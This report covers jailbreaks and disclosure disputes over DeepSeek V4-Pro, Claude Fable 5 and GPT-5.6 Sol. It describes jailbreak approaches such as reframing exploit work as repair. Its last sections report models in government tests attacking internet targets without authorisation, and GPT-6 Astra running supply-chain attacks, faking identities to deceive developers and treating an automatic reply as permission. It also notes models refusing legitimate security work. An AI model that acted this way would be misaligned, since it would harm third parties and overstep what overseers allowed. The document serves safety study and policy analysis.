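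None of this protects the copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek cannot recall them or force an update, and their owners can train the model further until it stops refusing. In February 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* demonstrated this weakness on a distilled version of R1. It found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but customers train those models through online services that the developers can restrict or close. Transformer cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which still circulates widely although it was withdrawn after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

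The closest equivalent to a patch for open weights is a new model, which users must choose to install. DeepSeek published one, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August, 94 days after FAR.AI's report. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, compares it with the April version and finds that safety improved substantially. But safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which they adjust to the model's responses. Extra guardrails around the model restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek could add these guardrails to its own service without changing the model.

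DeepSeek commissioned and paid for this assessment. Concordia says that DeepSeek had no influence on the tests or findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* adds that Concordia has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek. These ties are a reason for some caution about the reported improvement, but less about the poor results under attack, which reflect badly on DeepSeek.

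The published findings do not show whether the old V3.2 jailbreak works on the August version, and neither do the tests that Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, ran in October on the later V4.1 Flash. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun found stronger safety controls than in earlier V4 models, but it studied how the model behaves as an agent, for instance whether it disables software meant to shut it down. It is also unclear whether FAR.AI's report contributed to the August improvements, which DeepSeek may have planned before May.

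The company can avoid unpatchable copies of a model only by keeping its weights private. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that in December 2026 the company announced it might do so for models at or beyond the frontier in a given area of risk, unless its own analysis documented a margin of safety.

### Whom a finder should tell

Struppek and colleagues do not mention notifying DeepSeek. FAR.AI's general policy, as they describe it, is to tell developers about weaknesses they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Both parts of the policy apply to the V4-Pro jailbreaks, because DeepSeek could patch its API but not the downloaded copies. Under that policy, FAR.AI should have told DeepSeek about the API weakness first, and it may have done so.

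FAR.AI described the attacks in general terms and left out the prompts. This offers some protection against the two attacks it developed itself, but little against the public jailbreak, because anyone who reads the report learns which old text to look for. Waiting 90 days also offered less benefit for that jailbreak, because attackers could already have tried the text on V4-Pro.

DeepSeek is still the obvious first recipient of a report, as only it can protect the official service and train the next version. But other companies also run the model on their servers and sell or lend access to it. NVIDIA began offering the August version on 24 August, eleven days after the model's release, with a notice that the model is not NVIDIA's own. A host can add a filter that protects all its customers, which DeepSeek cannot do for it. Warning every host is difficult because anyone may run a copy without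 telling DeepSeek. Sending a working prompt to dozens of companies also makes a leak more likely, a problem that also arises when one jailbreak affects several developers.

Publishing a report and hoping that hosts read it is not enough. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which it had commissioned from Superagent. The companies said that, as far as they knew, it was the first public study of these models' safety properties. FAR.AI had published its results on V4-Pro two months earlier, so Ubicloud and Superagent had either missed those results or not counted them.

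Businesses that build on the model need to know that its refusals fail under simple attacks and that they should add their own protection. They can learn both from a public summary, without seeing the jailbreak prompt. Palo Alto Networks gave companies similar advice after its tests in 2025.

Governments cannot repair the model either, but they can warn its users and decide whether their own agencies should run it. FAR.AI's findings were new to officials too, because CAISI's April evaluation of V4-Pro, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covered capabilities and cost but not safeguards. Before publishing its July leaderboard, which included no DeepSeek model, FAR.AI sent an unredacted report to frontier companies. It also offers that report on request to government bodies, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The same arrangement would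 suit an open-weight model if the finder also included the model's larger hosts.

### Removable safeguards and the hosted default

FAR.AI's report arguably added very little, because a capable group that wanted V4-Pro's help with a weapon could already download the open-weight model and train away its refusals. CAISI also put the model about eight months behind the leading US models, roughly level with GPT-5. How much capability the jailbreak adds is a separate question that belongs in the severity rating.

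The argument is sound for a group with money and technical staff, but weaker for everyone else because V4-Pro is expensive to run. CAISI used data-centre chips for its tests, while the public jailbreak takes 15 minutes and access to DeepSeek's API. Most users probably do rely on a hosted version, though nobody can count the private copies. The Straits Times reports that V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on the online platform OpenRouter in the week after its release. That is heavy use of a hosted model, but there is no comparable figure for downloads.

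The report matters most to a business that uses V4-Pro in a chatbot for its customers. Those customers cannot retrain the model, and they normally cannot change the system prompt or write the start of an answer, so they cannot use two of FAR.AI's three attacks. The third, the public jailbreak, needs only the message box. A business that runs its own copy also lacks DeepSeek's filters and has to install its own if it wants any. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raised this concern about self-hosting. Such a business could have tried the old jailbreak on its chatbot the day FAR.AI published, and added a filter if the jailbreak worked.

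## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: Amazon's report and the US export order

FAR.AI made its findings on DeepSeek-V4-Pro public. A month later, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's new flagship, Claude Fable 5, and Amazon reported it privately to Anthropic and the US government. Officials learned of it on Thursday 11 June 2026. By late the next evening, Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for all customers worldwide.

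### One model, two products

Fable 5 belongs to what Anthropic calls its Mythos class of models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

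On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. Flagged requests go instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions and admitted that some flagged requests would be harmless.

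Anthropic reported good results from its tests before release. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams found none for long tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. One unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Amazon's later finding is consistent with this result because the partner's requests were openly harmful, unlike the wording that worked for Amazon.

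*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5's capabilities because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Who told whom, and when

Two Fortune reporters, Herrera and Nolan (2026), give the most detailed account in *The week that changed AI*. They write that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing the newly released model, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

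Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. These differences affect how one judges Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, because answering a government's question is a smaller step than setting out to warn officials about another company's product.

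None of these accounts gives the day Amazon told Anthropic. If the researchers began after the release, as Herrera and Nolan imply, Anthropic had at most about two days before officials knew. Project Zero normally gives software vendors 90 days.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict more sharply. An administration official told Axios that the government talked with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, without any details of the threat. According to Financial Express, officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. The 24-hour figure is possible only if they contacted Anthropic almost as soon as they heard from Amazon.

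The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the government asked for a fix and Anthropic did nothing. Herrera and Nolan write that officials demanded either a fix or a withdrawal, and that Anthropic argued the jailbreak was simple and other available models could do the same.

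### What the order covered

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national in the US as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available for about three and a half days.

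According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic had to infer that a jailbreak prompted the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, the company complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

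The jailbreak can explain only part of the order, because it works equally well for Americans and foreigners, and Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. Officials had also been worried for weeks about foreign access, which fits the order better. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

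Some officials also suspected that people linked to China had already gained access, though reports differ on how. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that such a group may have used the same jailbreak as Amazon. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) describes a suspicion that the group had accessed Mythos 5. Officials have not released evidence for either account. Anthropic said that it blocks access from China and that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

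### What Amazon's researchers showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report before the order. Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

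Moussouris described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked it to look for security problems, but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that such scripts could become proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. She added that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

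Several people told Axios that Amazon was concerned mainly about these proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams write them to understand a flaw and check a repair, but an attacker can start from the same code. Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention a proof of concept and referred only to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris credits the researchers' manual work with a larger role in producing such code than Anthropic does, and only the unpublished report could show how much the model did alone.

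Fable 5 refused the task under one description and did it under another, so the researchers got past a safeguard, and Anthropic calls the technique a bypass. Moussouris denies that it was one, and calls help with finding, repairing and testing "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". Her objection makes more sense as a complaint about where Anthropic had put the safeguard, because a model cannot repair a security flaw without locating it, and defenders need help locating flaws as much as attackers do.

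### Anthropic's test of weaker models

If older models could do the same things, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic tested this and published the result on 30 June. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic lists eight models for the single exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

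Anthropic ran this test itself, at a time when the result mattered a great deal to its business. It did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or its rule for deciding that two demonstrations were the same. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a repeat of the test. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter in which more than a hundred security professionals made a similar claim. They named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as having similar abilities, but they reported no test of Amazon's material. Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not read the paper. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, had at least spoken with the technical staff involved, and he told Axios that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

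Moussouris says Amazon's researchers also tried their requests on Opus, so their paper may already contain part of an independent comparison. She does not say how Opus did.

Even a perfect replication of Amazon's tests would not show what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same wording on a large program with a subtle flaw that nobody had found, where a Mythos-class model should have its advantage. Amazon used known and planted flaws, and Anthropic found that weaker models could handle them too. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is a fair description of what Amazon demonstrated. To show that the technique could not expose them, Anthropic would have had to try it on harder targets and report the results.

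A cautious official could reasonably have worried about this gap on 12 June. Two and a half weeks later, the company and the government had both studied the report, but neither had announced a harder test in which the technique gave an attacker something new. This is modest evidence that Anthropic was right about the technique's severity.

### Whether Anthropic should have paused Fable 5

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident". In the source's view, the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

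The officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without very strong safeguards. Within three days of the public release, a major cloud company told the government that it had got past those safeguards with ordinary wording. Officials could not judge within hours how widely the technique worked, and the assurance they received came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. A pause of a few days would have cost Anthropic money, but wrongly leaving the model available might have helped somebody attack a bank.

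Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. If the government applied that standard across the industry, the company wrote, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers do find narrow jailbreaks in every major model, but officials did not propose to apply the standard to all of them. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic's warning therefore overstated the order's immediate effect, but it becomes more accurate as more models reach the Mythos level.

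The company has a stronger complaint about procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out an open process based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, calls the order a significant new application of export law. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

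Personal hostility made the argument harder to settle. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and an unnamed source complained to Axios that the company had consulted a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris. Her politics don't affect whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit. Still, Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if it had asked someone the officials trusted for a second reading, or had sent the whole report to the government's own testers.

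### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and the company and the government talked every day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The version without cybersecurity safeguards came back before the version with them, which again suggests that the government cared a great deal about who was using the models.

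Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In exchange, the company promised to search for security risks and deal with those it finds, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

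### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic also trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. It does not give the number of trials or say how well the classifier works on other wordings of the same idea. Researchers from the government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, the only source for their verdict, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

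As a trade-off, Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained before the ban that the model was too restrictive. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's 99 percent figure is evidence against the first part of her prediction, at least for the exact technique, while the extra false alarms support the second.

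The fix, a classifier, sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test and wrote the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user gets much the same help. The classifier improves security only if the technique would have got more out of Fable 5 on harder targets, which nobody has publicly tested.

Anthropic's explanation rests on its safety margin. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, but they also block requests that fall well short of that. A wider margin makes the model safer but blocks more harmless uses. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers but stayed within the margin, without reaching anything dangerous.

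An outsider cannot easily check this, because Anthropic decides what counts as dangerous. Amazon's researchers saw the model refuse and then answer, which looks the same whether the answer is close to dangerous or far from it. The safety margin also creates more bypasses for people to find. Anthropic says that other public models could discover the flaws described in Amazon's report without any bypass. If so, nobody could have reported the same behaviour in those models as a jailbreak. If governments treat every bypass as a sign of danger, they give developers a reason to block less.

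### Reporting to a government

Coordinated disclosure leaves the response to the vendor, but a government can act on its own. Amazon told Anthropic before it told officials, and published nothing. The US government still issued the export order about a day after Jassy's call, before Amazon, Anthropic and the officials had agreed how serious the finding was. They worked on that question afterwards, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and that it had opened a reporting programme on the platform HackerOne.

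Researchers who report a weakness to officials also lose control over what happens next. Jassy had raised a concern about all frontier models, but the government restricted only one company's. Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. Telling a government about a dangerous jailbreak can still be right, particularly when a developer ignores the finding or attackers are already using it. But the report needs to include which weaker models can do the same, what the researchers tried that failed, and how much work they did by hand, because a reader without a laboratory would otherwise have to guess. Amazon's report may have contained some of this. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, could have checked the report, though it is unclear whether he consulted the centre before he signed the letter.

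Anthropic has since promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The export order may have contributed to that decision, but President Trump had also signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter.

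There is less evidence about researchers. Axios reported a worry in the industry that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research, and one person predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". These expectations do not establish that anyone has held back a finding. Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 on 10 June and continued to post about the model in July.

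Some defenders have turned to models with fewer restrictions. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that tried to review the security of its own open-source project with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One model stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a weaker model, so the team finished with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also used GLM 5.2 to analyse an attack on its systems in July after running into the guardrails of US models. Neither case can be traced specifically to the new classifier, because Fable 5 had blocked much security work since its release.

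## GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026: findings from a government institute

On 9 July 2026, eight days after Anthropic restored Fable 5, OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model's safeguards before the release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some kept working over long tasks. This weakness was broader than the one Amazon had reported in Fable 5, but the US government issued no order against the release.

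AISI does not appear to have published its own account of these tests. In late November, its blog listed no post on Sol's safeguards. The public account is one paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so OpenAI wrote the summary of AISI's results on its own model.

### What AISI found

Sol has a two-stage monitor like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Sol's covers cybersecurity as well as biology. The second stage, which OpenAI calls the "safety reasoner", decides whether to block an answer. OpenAI also added classifiers that track the model's internal activity while it writes and pause the answer if it seems likely to become harmful.

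AISI's testers had "grey-box" access, meaning they saw more of the system than an ordinary user but not all of it. They could read the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the text in which it works out its decision). They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message, so they could learn a good deal from a failed attempt about what to change. In each round of testing, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response.

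Some of AISI's jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says AISI often developed them "within hours", but does not give the number of jailbreaks, the number of rounds or the total hours. Readers therefore can't calculate the hours of work per jailbreak, as they could from OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.

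The long tasks matter because OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise rapidly and the model would do the task less well. By that reasoning, AISI had found the most important kind of weakness.

The harm an attacker could have done with such a jailbreak depends on Sol's abilities, which AISI tested separately. Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences, if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. The security lab Irregular set Sol 197 challenges to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine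 hardest. Sol would therefore have been capable of helping an attacker with a universal jailbreak against poorly defended targets, but unreliable against others.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the fixes

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not see the classifiers' labels in real time. An outsider would therefore probably need longer than AISI did to develop a jailbreak. But once a jailbreak is finished, anyone who obtains the text can use it without having seen the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI gives no comparison with testers who had only ordinary access, so the size of AISI's advantage is unknown.

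OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. The difference in wording may mean nothing, but read literally, OpenAI claims only to have tried to mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported.

AISI has not publicly confirmed the fixes. OpenAI's card includes no AISI retest of the version that went on sale, and the only AISI opinion it reports on this point is that further red-teaming would find similar jailbreaks.

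AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the spring. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. For both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the public accounts contain only OpenAI's own claim that it dealt with the reported jailbreaks.

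OpenAI published measurements for a jailbreak it found itself. It used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, before the fix | 10.0% |
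| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, after the fix | 0% |

The jailbreak barely affected Sol's ability, so nearly all the protection came from the blocking. The fix worked completely against this attack, but that result applies only to this attack, and OpenAI gives no such figures for AISI's jailbreaks.

The best attack from this large automatic search solved only one task in ten, which is a little surprising given that AISI's testers often needed only hours to develop jailbreaks that worked over long tasks. The two results are hard to compare without a success rate for AISI's attacks, and the detailed feedback AISI got from the monitors must have helped its testers. But the results are a reason not to treat the automatic search as a substitute for skilled testers.

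OpenAI says it continues the automatic search after release and reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. In August it replaced one of its ChatGPT models with new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists the same safeguards for the new versions as in July.

### Testing by agreement

The companies that bypassed GPT-5's safeguards in 2025 tested the released product and decided for themselves whom to tell and what to publish. With Sol, OpenAI gave AISI early access and inside information, and AISI reported its findings privately. OpenAI worked on fixes before most people could use the model, then published a seven-sentence summary.

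The arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such agreements with both AISI and the US government's CAISI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's system card does not set out the terms, so readers cannot tell whether AISI may publish a finding against OpenAI's wishes, whether OpenAI edits the published findings, or what happens if the two disagree about a fix.

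Testers gain time and a better view of the system, which can change what they find. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and attacked the released version in July 2025. CAISI found two new flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could give an attacker remote control of the systems the agent was using in that session. A team trying to publish within a day of release might have stopped at the first conclusion.

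Private testing before release also protects users, because few people depend on the model yet and the testers don't have to publish anything an attacker could copy. AISI sells no protective software, so it lacks the commercial motive that made the GPT-5 reports harder to trust.

The drawback is that AISI loses control over what the public learns. OpenAI chose which facts to include and left out those a reader would need to judge how weak the safeguards were. AISI also needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid a public quarrel, though there is no evidence that it softened anything here. The paragraph in the card is unflattering to OpenAI, and AISI has since published detailed reports on later OpenAI models under its own name.

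AISI's testing of Sol also had no pass mark. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round up to the release, and OpenAI released the model anyway. An internal advisory group had recommended release on the basis of a longer, confidential report, and OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find. That is a reasonable aim, but the card sets no minimum number of hours that finding one must take before OpenAI will release a model.

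Outside testers can publish more than AISI did about its jailbreaks, for which it gave no success rate or comparison with other models. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave both. It had worked with OpenAI before the release, and it tested Sol's biology safeguards once the model was available to a limited group. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. It answered 99 percent of the safe prompts correctly. OpenAI reports a more favourable result in its card, with its monitoring system flagging 94.8 percent of risky biology cases in the company's own test set. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about which questions are dangerous.

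### Why no export order followed

US officials do not seem to have explained publicly why they issued no order against GPT-5.6, though they had already influenced its release. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI coordinated the limited preview in June with the government.

Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) says the government requested the limited preview. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes restricting access as the government's decision. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* describes talks about a framework in line with an executive order on assessing national security risks. In each version, officials got a restricted release without sending a letter like the one Anthropic received. Fable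 5 had been public for three days when officials acted, so they could limit access only by taking it away from existing users.

OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release when it announced the preview. Sol had stayed below "Critical", the highest level in the company's risk framework, because it did not produce a complete exploit on its own in tests with the browsers Chromium and Firefox. But OpenAI added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. The announcement documents OpenAI's reasons for caution but does not establish why the government was content with a general release on 9 July.

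Any further explanation is speculative, but officials may have considered Sol less dangerous than Anthropic's Mythos-class models. One official had suggested the same about other models in June. The newsletter writer thezvi also wrote in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was "still short of Mythos". But the scores were close on at least one test, ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit software flaws. Sol scored 73.5 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 74.2 percent, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

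Officials may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic, or wanted to avoid another shutdown so soon after the first. They may not have known of AISI's findings before OpenAI published them, because AISI is a British body and OpenAI does not say whom else it told.

The comparison weakens the explanation that officials based the June order mainly on how much a jailbreak could unblock. By that measure, they had more reason to stop Sol than Fable 5. The different treatment of the two models fits better with the other concerns about Anthropic, especially about who had access to Mythos. This is only modest evidence, because the government heard about Amazon's jailbreak while Fable 5 was on sale, whereas OpenAI had weeks to work on AISI's findings before Sol's general release.

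### Tests with the safeguards switched off

AISI has since published two reports on OpenAI's next flagships, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested with cyber safeguards off. These results are easy to confuse with the findings on Sol, but the tests measure different things. Testing with safeguards on shows how hard they are to bypass, while testing with them off shows what the model can do, or what it does when nothing intervenes. A model can do alarming things with its safeguards off and still be very hard to jailbreak, while a weak model may be easy to jailbreak but of little use to an attacker.

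Testing with the safeguards off is itself risky, as AISI discovered in July. It had asked models to break into systems in a closed test but left them connected to the internet without saying exactly what they were allowed to do there. In 10 of 122 runs, the models carried out 19 unauthorised attacks on the open internet, according to Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, carried out two. Sol opened accounts with outside companies and tried to put a malicious server into use, but no outside service connected to it. OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August.

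For the next test, AISI used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so that no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes how the model behaved there before its public release. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside the agreed scope. AISI switched off the classifiers because they are designed to block such attacks and would have hidden what the model attempted.

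In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

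GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Part of the 29.2 percent may therefore be due to an ambiguous reply that a human supervisor would not have given.

AISI's testers had not asked for an attack on outside targets, so none of this is a jailbreak. The rates don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use. AISI says the main limitation of its testing is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It claims only that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

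AISI's report of 1 December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), measured the models' ability to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI built the network over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal.

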